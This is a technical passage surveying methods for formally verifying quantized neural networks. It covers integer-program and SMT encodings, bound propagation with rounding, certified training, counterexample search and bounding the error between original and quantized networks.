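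#### Clipping

A clip first takes the larger of the value and the lower limit, then the smaller of the result and the upper limit. Each choice needs one switch and a large constant M, as in the encoding of ReLU. To clip v to the range 0 to 15, let m be the value after the lower limit and n the final value:

m ≥ v, m ≥ 0, m ≤ v + M(1 − b), m ≤ M·b

n ≤ m, n ≤ 15, n ≥ m − M·c, n ≥ 15 − M(1 − c).

The switches b and c are each 0 or 1. If v = 20, then m = 20, and c = 0 would require n to be both at least 20 and at most 15. This is impossible, so c must be 1, which forces n = 15.

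### Three integer encodings

QVIP uses a different method, with a separate switch for each value that the neuron can output. In the example, h1 has three steps, so there are three switches a0, a1 and a2:

a0 + a1 + a2 = 1 and n1 = a1 + 2·a2

−M·a0 + 0.5·a1 + 1.5·a2 ≤ 2x < 0.5·a0 + 1.5·a1 + M·a2.

Exactly one switch is on, and the second line requires 2x to lie on that switch's step. At x = 0.3, only a1 = 1 satisfies the constraints. This encoding covers both rounding and clipping with four constraints per neuron, but a neuron with 6-bit outputs needs 64 switches. Interval bounds help here too. In the paper's worked example, they rule out every value except 0 to 8 for one neuron, so it needs 9 switches instead of 64.

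The encoding in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) is a mixed-integer program because it keeps some unknowns as real numbers. Huang and colleagues, who describe this encoding, say that in their experience pure integer programs are easier to solve. They also point out that both this work and QVIP used small networks and simple quantization schemes.

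Huang and colleagues' tool, EQV, uses one integer variable for the rounded value and binary variables only for the clip. Its main advantage is that it follows PyTorch's scheme, which allows any real scales and nonzero zero points. A bit shift can't represent an arbitrary rescaling factor such as s_w·s_x/s_y, but a linear program can use it as a constant coefficient, so the value before rounding is still linear in the variables. Like PyTorch, EQV merges ReLU into the clip. It also folds batch normalization, a rescaling step that is fixed after training, into the weights and biases.

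### Results for QVIP

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with Henzinger and colleagues' SMT tool on 6-bit digit classifiers, allowing one processor thread and up to two hours per image. The table shows the percentage of images each tool settled.

| Hidden layers | Tool | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | SMT | 100 | 94 | 73 | 55 |
| 64 | QVIP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
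| 100 | SMT | 84 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | QVIP | 100 | 97 | 95 | 81 |
| 64 and 32 | SMT | 42 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 and 32 | QVIP | 98 | 86 | 44 | 20 |

On the smallest network at radius 4, the SMT tool took 4,800 seconds in total on the images it could settle, and QVIP took 11 seconds on the same images. Adding a second hidden layer makes verification much harder for both tools than widening the first does. The paper says QVIP scales to 894 neurons, but 784 of these are inputs and 10 are outputs, so the largest network has 100 hidden neurons.

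Bit width is a poor predictor of how long a solver will take. With 28 threads, QVIP settled 24.5% of the images at radius 4 on the 6-bit network with two hidden layers. On the 8-bit version, which has four times as many steps per neuron, it settled all of them in less than half a second on average. Giacobbe and colleagues had seen the opposite with their SMT encoding, which failed as they added bits. The likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with simulated rounding, and those with more bits tolerated larger input changes. A radius well below the largest safe one is easy to prove safe and a radius well above it is easy to refute, so the slow cases are those close to it.

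### Results for EQV

Huang and colleagues trained seven digit classifiers, quantized them with PyTorch's default static scheme and tested their robustness on 100 random images. In the table, "2 × 512" means two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Each entry gives the percentages of images proved robust, shown to be unsafe and left undecided after 30 minutes per image. Where these add up to less than 100, the remaining images are probably ones that the network mislabelled from the start.

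| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| 2 × 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
| 3 × 100 | 93 / 3 / 4 | 45 / 6 / 49 | 12 / 18 / 70 | 0 / 46 / 54 |
| 2 × 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
| 2 × 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
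| Convolutional, 4 channels | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 31 / 64 / 3 | 11 / 87 / 0 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 89 / 7 / 0 | 75 / 20 / 1 | 43 / 46 / 7 | 10 / 78 / 8 |

At radius 4, EQV settled 89% of the images even on the largest network. At radius 8, it proved 16% of the images robust and left 82% undecided.

EQV first tries to prove the property with bounds and to refute it with a gradient search, and it solves the integer program only if both fail. With a limit of five minutes per image, the integer program alone timed out on 97 of 100 images for the largest network at radius 4. Adding the bounds reduced this to 16, and adding the search reduced it to 15. The search matters more at large radii. On the 2 × 256 network at radius 16, 99 images timed out with or without the bounds, and the search cut this to 50. The largest speed-up was on the four-channel convolutional network at radius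 4, where the total time for 100 images fell from 28,235 seconds to 205. The bounds don't always help, and on the 1 × 100 network at radius 12, adding them increased the timeouts from 31 to 36.

Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP for comparison. On the 1 × 100 network at radius 8, QVIP timed out on all 100 images and EQV on 2. They warn that this result is only a rough guide, because QVIP doesn't support PyTorch's scheme and the two tools therefore verified networks with the same layout but different weights and arithmetic. QVIP did much better in its own tests on an 8-bit network of that layout, where it settled every image at radii 6 and 10 in under a second on average. Its performance evidently depends heavily on how the network was trained, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the quality of the encoding.

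Exact answers also show how often quantization changes robustness. For the 1 × 100 network at radius 4, two images went from safe to unsafe after quantization, and two went from unsafe to safe. At radius 12, 27 images became unsafe and 16 became safe. For those 27, a proof that the original network was robust would not have held for the quantized one. These changes include the effects of rounding both the weights and the activations.

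### Encodings with fewer switches

Encoding a quantized activation with one binary variable per step uses more variables than necessary, because k binary variables can label 2^k steps. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact encoding in which the number of variables is about log₂ of the number of steps. A neuron with 64 possible outputs needs 6 variables instead of 64, and one with 256 needs 8 instead of 256.

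Each step gets a binary code and a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The activation is the weighted sum of the step values. Each position in the code has a switch, with one constraint that forces the weights of all steps with a 1 there to zero when the switch is off, and another that does the same for steps with a 0 when it is on. In the example, h1 has the steps 0, 1 and 2, with codes 00, 01 and 11. Setting the switches to 01 rules out step 2, which has a 1 in the first position, and step 0, which has a 0 in the second. Only step 1 is left, so its weight must be 1.

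Li and colleagues want few switches because their encoding is meant for Ising machines, special-purpose hardware that searches over a limited number of yes-or-no variables. They report halving the switches on a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. That figure is for the ReLU version of their encoding, where two pieces need one switch instead of two, and doesn't measure the much larger saving that a quantized activation should allow. The network is also no larger than the one Henzinger and colleagues described in 2020. On an ordinary solver, fewer switches may not save time, since the encoding still has one real-valued weight for each step.

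### One-bit networks

In a binarized network, every weight and activation is +1 or −1. The product of a weight and an input is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so computing a neuron's output only requires counting the agreements and comparing the count with a threshold. With inputs (+1, −1, +1) and weights (+1, +1, −1), one pair agrees and two differ, so the sum is −1. The condition that at least t of the n pairs agree translates directly into a formula for a SAT solver, with no multiplication circuits.

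Zhang and colleagues trace this approach to work by Narodytska and colleagues, and describe QVIP's encoding as a generalization of theirs to several bits. Other researchers turn the network into a decision diagram, a graph in which each input follows a path to its label. They can then use the diagram to answer many questions with little computation, including how many inputs get a given label, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the method can extend to several bits per value. Henzinger and colleagues say the SAT approach can verify one-bit networks "of decent size", but Huang and colleagues cite evidence that verification scales worse for one-bit networks than for real-valued ones. Few deployed networks use the one-bit format.

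### Counting the inputs that violate a property

If the inputs are on a finite grid and the network is not robust, a verifier can compute the fraction of inputs for which the property holds. In the integer version of the example, X can take 17 values, and the property fails for the eight from 4 to 11, so it holds on 9/17 of the region, or about 53%.

In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2, a tool that computes this fraction without running every input. It goes through the network one neuron at a time and considers three cases for each: the lower limit applies, the upper limit applies, or neither does. In the last case, it introduces a new whole number for the rounded value and relates it to the sum through the two rounding inequalities. It drops any combination of cases that an SMT solver finds impossible.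 For each remaining combination, the solver finds an input with the wrong label, excludes it and looks for another until there are none left. If time runs out, the count so far is a valid lower bound.

In one example, two networks detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Two of the measurements may vary, which gives a region of 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. An ordinary verifier would classify both networks as unsafe. VerQ2 counts the mislabeled inputs, finding 12 for one network and 273 for the other. Results from a single region may not reflect a network's overall robustness. Averaged over 11 regions, the network with 273 errors was more robust, at 0.954 compared with 0.904.

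In a larger test with 160 tasks, 11 of the 22 measurements could vary, so a region held billions of inputs. The networks had at most 70 hidden neurons and 8-bit values. VerQ2 gave an exact answer for 119 tasks within 30 minutes. In 114 of these there were no errors, which an ordinary verifier could also have proved. VerQ2 took 56 seconds per task on these 114, compared with an estimated 22 hours for trying every input. It finished only 5 of the 46 tasks that did have errors to count, even though the networks were small.

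### Choosing an encoding

The choice of encoding should depend first on the device's arithmetic, because a proof that assumes the wrong rounding rule is useless, however fast it is. EQV's encoding can handle a PyTorch model with arbitrary scales and zero points, but the published SMT and QVIP encodings can't. If the device rescales by shifting, all three can be used, and the integer programs have been faster in tests so far.

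Bit vectors are still the better choice when a property concerns individual bits, which is awkward to write as linear inequalities, or when a device's register might overflow. Bit-vector addition can wrap around as a hardware register does, while an integer program treats every sum as exact. Computing bounds first is worthwhile for either encoding, since the bounds accounted for most of the improvement in Henzinger and colleagues' test and in EQV's results at small radii.

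| Method | Rescaling factors | Yes-or-no unknowns per neuron | Most hidden neurons tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues, bit vectors | Powers of two | Every bit of the sum and its products | 96, or 64 if QVIP's description is right |
| QVIP | Powers of two | One for each reachable output value | 100 |
| EQV | Any | Switches for the clip, plus a whole number | 1,024 |
| VerQ2, counting | Powers of two | Three cases, plus a whole number | 70 |

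### Reading a timeout

A timeout leaves open whether the property holds. On EQV's largest network at radius 8, 16% of the images were provably robust, 2% were unsafe and the rest timed out, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 16% to 98%. The share among solved images, about 89%, isn't a reliable estimate because the unsolved images aren't a random sample. Solvers tend to time out when the tested radius is close to an image's largest safe radius.

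Timeouts also distort comparisons of speed. Huang and colleagues count each one as 300 seconds, so a total of 30,000 seconds for 100 images means the method settled none of them, and the true time could be far longer. Henzinger and colleagues leave timeouts out of their averages, which makes a method that settles only easy images look faster than it is.

How much extra computing time helps depends on the network. Raising EQV's time limit from 5 to 30 minutes reduced the number of undecided images at radius 8 from 72 to 49 on the 3 × 100 network, but only from 87 to 82 on the 2 × 512 network. Running the ILP solver and the bound computation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

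Verifying a smaller region is often more useful. If a network is robust at some radius, it's also robust at every smaller one, so a binary search can find the largest radius at which the solver can prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues ran this search with QVIP on 100 images, allowing two hours for each. They found the exact maximum for 68 images on a 6-bit network and 59 on a 4-bit one, with average radii of 9 and 5. On EQV's largest network, reducing the radius from 8 to 4 cut the share of undecided images from 82% to 11%.

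## Faster checks by bounds and by search

Fast checks can often determine whether a quantized network satisfies a property without an exact solver. Bound propagation can prove the property, and counterexample search can refute it. Researchers developed both methods for ordinary networks, and both need only small changes to handle rounding and clipping.

### Rounding and clipping as ordinary layers

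Bound propagation needs a rule for every operation in the network. For rounding, Huang and colleagues reuse the two inequalities from their integer program but no longer require the result n to be a whole number. If v is the value before rounding, in grid steps, the rule is

v − 0.5 ≤ n ≤ v + 0.5.

Both bounds are linear in v, so DeepPoly can substitute them backward like any other linear bound.

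Clipping needs no new rule, because two ReLUs can do the same job. For the range 0 to 15,

clip(n) = 15 − ReLU(15 − ReLU(n)).

The inner ReLU raises negative values to 0, and the outer one caps the result at 15. With n = 20, the outer ReLU receives 15 − 20 = −5 and returns 0, so the result is 15. With n = 7, it receives 15 − 7 = 8 and returns 8, so the result is 7. If the lower limit is L instead of 0, L + ReLU(n − L) replaces the inner ReLU.

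If n lies between 2 and 9, both ReLUs are stable and the clip adds no slack. If n lies between −5 and 20, both are unstable. The upper line for the inner ReLU is then 0.8(n + 5), which gives an upper bound of 4 at n = 0, where the true result is 0. A single line over the whole clip would lower that bound to 3.75. Debbas and colleagues enclose rounding and clipping together for this reason, as the next section describes.

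In the example network, the half-step rule widens the bounds on y from exactly 0 to ±0.375, as calculated earlier. These bounds are sound but can't prove |y| ≤ 0.1, and no sound method could, because y reaches 0.25.

The upper bound of 0.375 on y depends on the verifier rounding the ends of each range as well as applying the half-step rule. Before rounding, h2 is between 0 and 1 grid steps, so the half-step rule alone puts it between −0.5 and 1.5 afterwards. The inner ReLU of the clip then appears unstable, as does the one for h1, and the best upper bound from the usual lines for unstable ReLUs is about 0.417. Rounding the ends rules out negative values for both h1 and h2, because 0 rounds to 0, so both ReLUs are stable.

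A counterexample to the relaxed problem may not be a counterexample for the quantized network. At x = 0.1, the rule allows h1 = 0.175 and h2 = 0, which gives y = 0.175 and breaks the limit. But 0.175 is not on the grid, and the quantized network outputs 0 at this input. The error comes from the rounding rule, so splitting the two ReLUs into cases can't remove it. A verifier that is complete for ReLU networks is therefore incomplete when it uses this rule.

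### Support in current verifiers

Huang and colleagues added both rules to Marabou, an open-source verifier that combines bound propagation with case splitting. As Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Marabou 2.0*, the verifier represents a question as a set of linear and nonlinear constraints. Whenever it splits a case, it recomputes the bounds, by default with DeepPoly/CROWN, and uses them to narrow the rest of the search.

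Users can also enter constraints by hand through Marabou's Python interface. Researchers did this for Decima, a graph neural network that schedules computing jobs and is hard to express as an ONNX file. The half-step inequalities are linear, so a user could enter them the same way. However, Marabou runs its layer-by-layer analysis only if it can infer the network's structure from the constraints. It might not recognize a pair of inequalities as a rounding layer, and the user would then lose the fast bounds.

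Luna, the 2026 bound propagator, has no rule for rounding. LeCates and Wu list its supported operations as fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalization, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and a few that rearrange arrays. A user could build the clip from ReLUs and subtractions, but supporting rounding would require new code to read the operation from the ONNX file, compute its interval bounds and supply its linear bounds. LeCates and Wu tested Luna on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 verification contest, and their description of those networks mentions no rounding layers. The contest therefore probably gives developers little reason to add support for rounding.

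If a verifier rejects a file because of a QuantizeLinear operation, removing the operation will let the file load, but the verifier will then analyse a network without activation rounding.

### Splitting the input region

Splitting the input into smaller boxes helps interval bounds more than it helps the half-step rule. For x between 0.8 and 0.9, the half-step lines still give y between −0.375 and 0.375, because the gap between them is one full step however small the box is. Interval bounds give the exact answer, y = 0. Since 2x lies between 1.6 and 1.8, it always rounds to 2, and x always rounds to 1, so the activations are constant at 0.5 and 0.25.

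Lechner and colleagues base a complete verifier on this behaviour. They describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and biases b changes these to

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The verifier then rescales, rounds and clips the two ends, μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. This gives valid bounds because none of these steps can reverse the order of two numbers. The same argument covers quantized versions of other activation functions that never decrease, such as sigmoid and tanh, which the published encodings for exact solvers don't support.

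In the integer version of the example network, the first neuron computes (2X + 8) >> 4. The range of X from 4 to 8 has centre 6 and half-width 2. Multiplying by 2 and adding 8 gives a centre of 20 and a half-width of 4, so the sum lies between 16 and 24. Dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 1 at both ends, so the neuron outputs 1 for all five inputs.

The full procedure keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the whole input region. It takes one box at a time and does the following:

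1. Compute interval bounds on the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the box is safe and needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, run a gradient search for a counterexample inside the box, and stop if it finds one.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half along its widest input and add both halves to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the network is robust.

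The same steps can prove that |y| ≤ 0.3 for the example network, although the linear bounds could not. The interval bounds on the whole region are too loose, and the search finds no counterexample because the property is true, so the procedure splits the region.

| Box | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Range of y | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 to 0 | Yes |
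| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.25 | No |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | Yes |

If the inputs lie on a finite grid, the procedure always ends, because at worst it splits until each box contains a single input, for which the bounds are exact. This argument doesn't apply to a region of real numbers, where boxes can always be split further.

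For images, this guarantee is mostly theoretical. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to four grey levels in either direction, halving every pixel's range just once would produce 2^784 boxes. The practical advantage is speed, because each layer needs only two matrix products, which graphics processors compute very quickly. The solvers in the previous section mostly run on ordinary processors.

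### Training a network to suit the bounds

Lechner and colleagues train the network so that its interval bounds become tight, instead of using a more precise way to compute the bounds. Their method, quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), computes the bounds for each training image and adjusts the weights to tighten them.

The training loss compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of each wrong one. Suppose the bounds put the correct label's score between 3 and 7 and a wrong label's score between 1 and 5. The wrong label's score could be higher by up to 5 − 3 = 2, so it adds 2 to the loss. If its highest possible score were below 3, it would add nothing. A loss of zero means the bounds already prove the image robust.

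QA-IBP uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding steps. Training takes 5 million steps in total. The first 5,000 use no intervals, and the radius then grows from 0 to 4 over the rest.

#### Results on digits and clothing

Lechner and colleagues trained two convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and activations, one for digit images and one for the clothing photos of Fashion-MNIST. They ran the splitting procedure on every test image for up to 20 seconds each. The table compares their results with those they quote for the SMT method of Henzinger and colleagues, whose networks had no such training. The accuracy columns give the percentage of images that the network labels correctly and that the method proved robust.

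| Images | Radius | SMT method | QA-IBP | Undecided with QA-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 (no change) | 97.1 | 99.2 | – |
| Digits | 1 | 99 | 98.8 | 0.35 |
| Digits | 4 | 53 | 95.6 | 3.47 |
| Clothing | 0 (no change) | 85.6 | 86.3 | – |
| Clothing | 1 | 76 | 80.0 | 3.93 |
| Clothing | 4 | 36 | 59.8 | 18.51 |

The SMT figure for digits at radius 1 is higher than the network's accuracy because the SMT figure comes from a subset of the test images. On the clothing photos at radius 4, 59.8% were provably robust and 18.51% were undecided, so the true share of robust images lies between 59.8% and about 78%.

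The networks differ in their layers, bit widths and training, so these results don't show that intervals are a stronger method than SMT solving for a given network. Training probably explains most of the gap, and a second test by Lechner and colleagues supports this explanation. It switched off splitting and used only the interval bounds and one gradient search per image. The undecided share rose from 3.47% to 3.51% on the digits at radius 4, and from 18.51% to 19.23% on the clothing photos. Each set has 10,000 test images, so splitting settled about 4 more digits and 72 more photos.

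Retraining can therefore make a network much easier to verify. If the network can't be changed, only the bounds and the splitting are available, and this study doesn't test how well they work on networks with ordinary training.

#### Where the training fails

QA-IBP did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. The outcome depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training.

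| Weight decay | Accuracy | Provably robust at radius 1 | Provably robust at radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The network was accurate or provably robust, but never both. Larger networks were also accurate but had no provable robustness, even on the digits and the clothing photos.

Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to clipping. During training, the bounds on many neurons reached the lowest and highest values that the integer type can hold, although the neurons' ordinary activations didn't. The clip's gradient is zero beyond those limits, and the straight-through estimator replaces only the gradient of the rounding, so training had no gradient for tightening those bounds. Clipping therefore helps a verifier but can stop a network from learning tight bounds. Lechner and colleagues suggest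 choosing the quantization range to fit the bounds instead of the ordinary activations.

### Tighter constraints for staircase activations

Linear programming is a compromise between fast bounds and an exact solver. If the switches in a mixed-integer program can take any value from 0 to 1, it becomes a linear program, which is much faster to solve. Its answer is still sound, because the relaxed problem includes every input-output pair the network can produce. But fractional switches also allow impossible combinations, and the more they allow, the less the linear program can prove.

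Take a neuron with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if x1 + x2 is at least 1.5, and 0 otherwise. With one switch z, a standard encoding is

y = z and 1.5z ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 + 0.5z.

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the sum is 1 and the neuron outputs 0. But a fractional z can be as large as 2/3 without breaking the constraints, so the linear program allows an output of 0.67. The encoding uses only the sum and ignores the limit on each input. Since x1 can't exceed 1, the neuron outputs 1 only if x2 is at least 0.5, so

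y ≤ 2·x2

is always true. Adding this inequality forces y to 0 at this input.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette derive all inequalities of this kind for any staircase activation. Together, these inequalities give the tightest possible linear description of a single neuron, known as an ideal formulation. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the solver starts with a few, solves the linear program, adds an inequality that the solution violates, and solves again. For a neuron with n inputs and k steps, their method finds a violated inequality in time proportional to n·log n + max(k, n). A general linear programming solver could also find one, but a single iteration can take on the order of n²k² operations.

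They tested the formulation on four digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The networks used DoReFa activations, a common quantized type, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps. They compared the formulation with the standard encoding, which the paper calls big-M, and with a version of DeepPoly adapted to staircases. For each radius, the table shows how many of 600 test images, 150 per network, each method proved robust. The radii correspond to about 2, 4, 6 and 8 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

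| Radius | DeepPoly | Big-M, relaxed | Staircase formulation, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 522 | 566 | 567 |
| 0.016 | 302 | 501 | 504 |
| 0.024 | 40 | 339 | 347 |
| 0.032 | 1 | 113 | 136 |

Most of the improvement over DeepPoly comes from solving a linear program, whichever formulation is used. Over all the radii, DeepPoly proved 865 cases, big-M proved 1,519, and the staircase formulation proved 35 more than big-M. The staircase formulation's advantage over big-M grows with the radius and the number of steps. On the network with 32 steps at the largest radius, it proved 44 images robust, compared with 33 for big-M. It took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds per image, compared with about 1.1 for big-M and about 0.3 for DeepPoly.

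The staircase formulation made little difference when the solver had to find the exact answer. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette ran both encodings on ten images with a limit of two or three minutes, in six combinations of network and radius. With either encoding, the solver finished only on the network with 4 steps at the smallest radius, taking 2.84 seconds on average. Finding the extra inequalities added another 1.14 seconds. In the other five combinations, the staircase formulation left a smaller gap between the best solution found and the best bound, but the difference was small compared with the variation between images. The paper's statement that the formulation beats big-M on solving time in most cases doesn't match these figures.

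### Searching for counterexamples

A gradient search starts from one input and repeatedly takes a small step that should bring the output closer to a violation. If a step leaves the allowed region, the search moves back to the nearest allowed input. Most researchers use the version called projected gradient descent (PGD).

PyTorch doesn't provide gradients for its quantized networks, so Huang and colleagues build a floating-point copy of the network just for the search. They replace each rounding step in the copy with

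round(v) + v − detach(v).

The function detach returns the same number but makes PyTorch treat it as a constant when computing gradients. At v = 0.6 the expression gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1, the correct rounded value. Its gradient is 1, because v contributes 1 and the other two terms contribute nothing. The search therefore uses the network's real outputs but follows gradients computed as if there were no rounding. This implements the straight-through estimator.

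Leaving out the rounding would give the same gradient for a single layer, but not for several. Suppose the neuron h1 = 0.25·round(2x) feeds a second neuron, ReLU(h1 − 0.2). At x = 0.3, the rounded h1 is 0.25, so the second neuron is on and outputs 0.05. The combined gradient is 0.5, so the search can move. Without rounding, h1 would be 0.15, the second neuron would be off and the gradient would be zero. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, so the copy has to keep the rounded values.

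The substitute gradient is also zero throughout the example network, so a search that follows it never leaves its starting point. Random sampling finds the failure easily because the property fails on half of the region, and ten random inputs all miss it with a probability of about 0.1%. The search can also compare the outputs at two inputs far enough apart to cross a step. Between x = 0.2 and x = 0.3, y rises from 0 to 0.25, which gives the search a direction. This takes one extra run of the network per input coordinate, or 784 extra runs for each move of the search on a digit image.

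Random sampling works less well in high dimensions, where counterexamples may fill only a tiny part of the region. Starting several gradient searches from different random inputs makes more sense. The splitting procedure does something similar, since it starts a new search in every box it can't prove safe.

Clipping can also stop a gradient-based search, because an activation at the limit of its range has a gradient of zero, even with the expression above. If many activations are at their limits, the search has little gradient information to guide it, and its failure to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than usual that none exists.

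### Which check to run first

Huang and colleagues recorded which part of EQV settled each image on the digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. At small radii, the bounds alone proved many images robust. At large radii, the bounds were too loose to be useful, and the gradient search settled most images by finding counterexamples. At intermediate radii, the integer program had to decide many images, though the bounds still sped it up by narrowing the range of each variable.

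In the example network, most rounded neurons have a constant output on a narrow range of inputs, so little is left to prove. As the range widens, each neuron can take more values and the bounds loosen, but counterexamples become more common and easier to find. Neither check works well close to the largest safe radius.

It's usually best to run both the bounds and the search before the exact solver, because they take seconds or less per image on networks of this size, while the solver may need half an hour. The exception is when the bounds are too loose to help the solver. On the 100-neuron classifier at radii 12 and 16, for example, adding them caused more timeouts. If the bounds nearly prove the property, a relaxed linear program is worth trying next. In the staircase tests at a radius of 0.024, DeepPoly proved 40 of 600 cases and the linear programs proved more than 330.

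What counts as a small radius depends on the network. On networks trained with QA-IBP, interval bounds and a single search settled more than 96% of the digit images at radius 4. DeepPoly is usually more precise than interval bounds, but it proved only about half of the cases at roughly the same radius on the DoReFa networks.

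## Bounding the difference between the quantized and the original network

A quantization error bound limits how far the outputs of the original and the quantized network can differ on the same input. For an original network f and a quantized version f̃, the claim to prove is that

|f̃(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε

for every input x in some region. If the network has several outputs, the claim can cover all of them or only one. An engineer may want such a bound for its own sake, for example to choose a bit width, or may use it to carry a proof about the original network over to the quantized one.

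### When an error bound can replace a new proof

The original example network outputs y = 0 for every x from 0 to 1, so it satisfies |y| ≤ 0.1 with a margin of 0.1. Any quantized version whose error is at most 0.1 therefore also satisfies the property and needs no separate verification. The version with rounded activations has errors of up to 0.25, which is more than the margin, and it violates the property.

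A classifier needs a larger margin, because its label depends on the gap between two scores. Quantization can lower the winning score by ε and raise another by ε, so the original gap must exceed 2ε throughout the region. Suppose the correct label always scores at least 6 in the original network and every other label scores at most 3. With ε = 1, the quantized scores are at least 5 and at most 4, so the label stays the same. With ε = 2, they could be 4 and 5, and the label could change. An ordinary verifier can supply a lower bound on the original gap, since it already computes one when it proves robustness.

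The labels may still agree when the gap between the scores is too small to guarantee it. For example, quantization might raise every score by 5, which is a large error but doesn't change the label. A verifier can avoid some of these inconclusive results by bounding the change in the gap directly, because errors that affect both scores equally then cancel.

For a single property, verifying the quantized network itself is usually simpler than bounding its difference from the original. An exact check of an error bound has to model both networks, which roughly doubles the size of the problem. Error bounds are more useful when several properties share an input region, when a fast method gives a tight enough bound, or when the requirement is that the quantized network behaves like the original. They are least useful for parameter-only quantization, since an ordinary verifier can be applied directly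 to the quantized network.

### Tracking the difference neuron by neuron

The obvious method, bounding each network's output separately and subtracting, can overestimate the error because it treats the networks as if they had unrelated weights and inputs. In the example, interval arithmetic puts the original network's output between −0.6 and 0.6 and the parameter-only version's between −0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting pairs the highest output of one network with the lowest output of the other, which gives an error bound of 1.1, although the true error is 0.

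Differential analysis instead computes a range for the difference at each neuron and passes it on to the next layer. Let h be the original activations that enter a layer, and let δ be the quantized activations minus the original ones. With quantized weights W̃ and biases b̃, the difference between the two layers before ReLU is

(W̃(h + δ) + b̃) − (Wh + b) = W̃δ + (W̃ − W)h + (b̃ − b).

The first term on the right is the error from earlier layers, and the other two come from rounding this layer's weights and biases. The weighted sum Wh, which is usually much larger than any of these three terms, cancels.

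In the parameter-only example, the two hidden neurons differ from the originals by −0.1x and −0.05x, which lie in [−0.1, 0] and [−0.05, 0]. Both neurons are on in both networks, so ReLU leaves these differences unchanged. Both networks also have the same output weights, 1 and −2, so the output error is δ1 − 2δ2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. This bound is just tight enough to carry over the proof of |y| ≤ 0.1. It is looser than the true error of 0 because the intervals leave out the fact that both differences depend on the same x.

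Rounding the activations adds an error of up to half a grid step, or 0.125, to each neuron. The differences now lie in [−0.225, 0.125] and [−0.175, 0.125], and the output error can be as large as

0.125 + 2 × 0.175 = 0.475.

The true maximum difference is 0.25. Separate intervals give a bound of 1.1. The tracked bound is less than half that, but it can't prove whether the difference stays within 0.1.

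ReLU and clipping complicate the analysis because a neuron can be on in one network and off in the other. Only the quantized network clips at an upper limit, so clipping can create a difference. Suppose the limit is 3.75, the original neuron outputs between 4 and 5, and the quantized neuron is always at the limit. The quantized output minus the original output then lies between −1.25 and −0.25. Clipping makes the quantized network alone easier to bound, as earlier sections explained, but it does not limit the original network's range. When the input region is large, that range can become very wide, and the error bound grows with it.

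### From quantized weights to quantized activations

The first differential tools, which Zhang and colleagues identify as ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and DiffRNN, handled quantized weights only. Paulsen and colleagues developed ReluDiff and NeuroDiff in 2020, and DiffRNN extended the idea to recurrent networks in 2021. All three tools are sound but incomplete. They compare two networks that have the same layout and unquantized activations but different weights.

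In 2021, a method based on semidefinite programming, another kind of optimization, bounded the error of networks with quantized activations. But Zhang and colleagues say it only scales to tiny networks, such as those with one input, one output and up to four hidden layers of 10 neurons.

The tool QEBVerif handles networks that quantize both parameters and activations. In a small example from the QEBVerif paper, a 4-bit network with two inputs, the largest error over one region is 0.067. It would be 0.044 if only the weights were quantized, so a tool that ignored activation rounding could report a bound that the deployed network exceeds.

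QEBVerif first runs a differential analysis like the one above. A ReLU neuron can be always on, always off, or on for some inputs and off for others, so the earlier tools consider nine combinations for each pair of neurons. Clipping gives the quantized neuron six possibilities, so QEBVerif has to consider 18. The analysis also has to start with a difference at the input, because the original network divides an 8-bit pixel by 255 and the quantized one treats it as a multiple of 1/256. A white pixel is 1 in the original network and about 0.996 in the quantized one.

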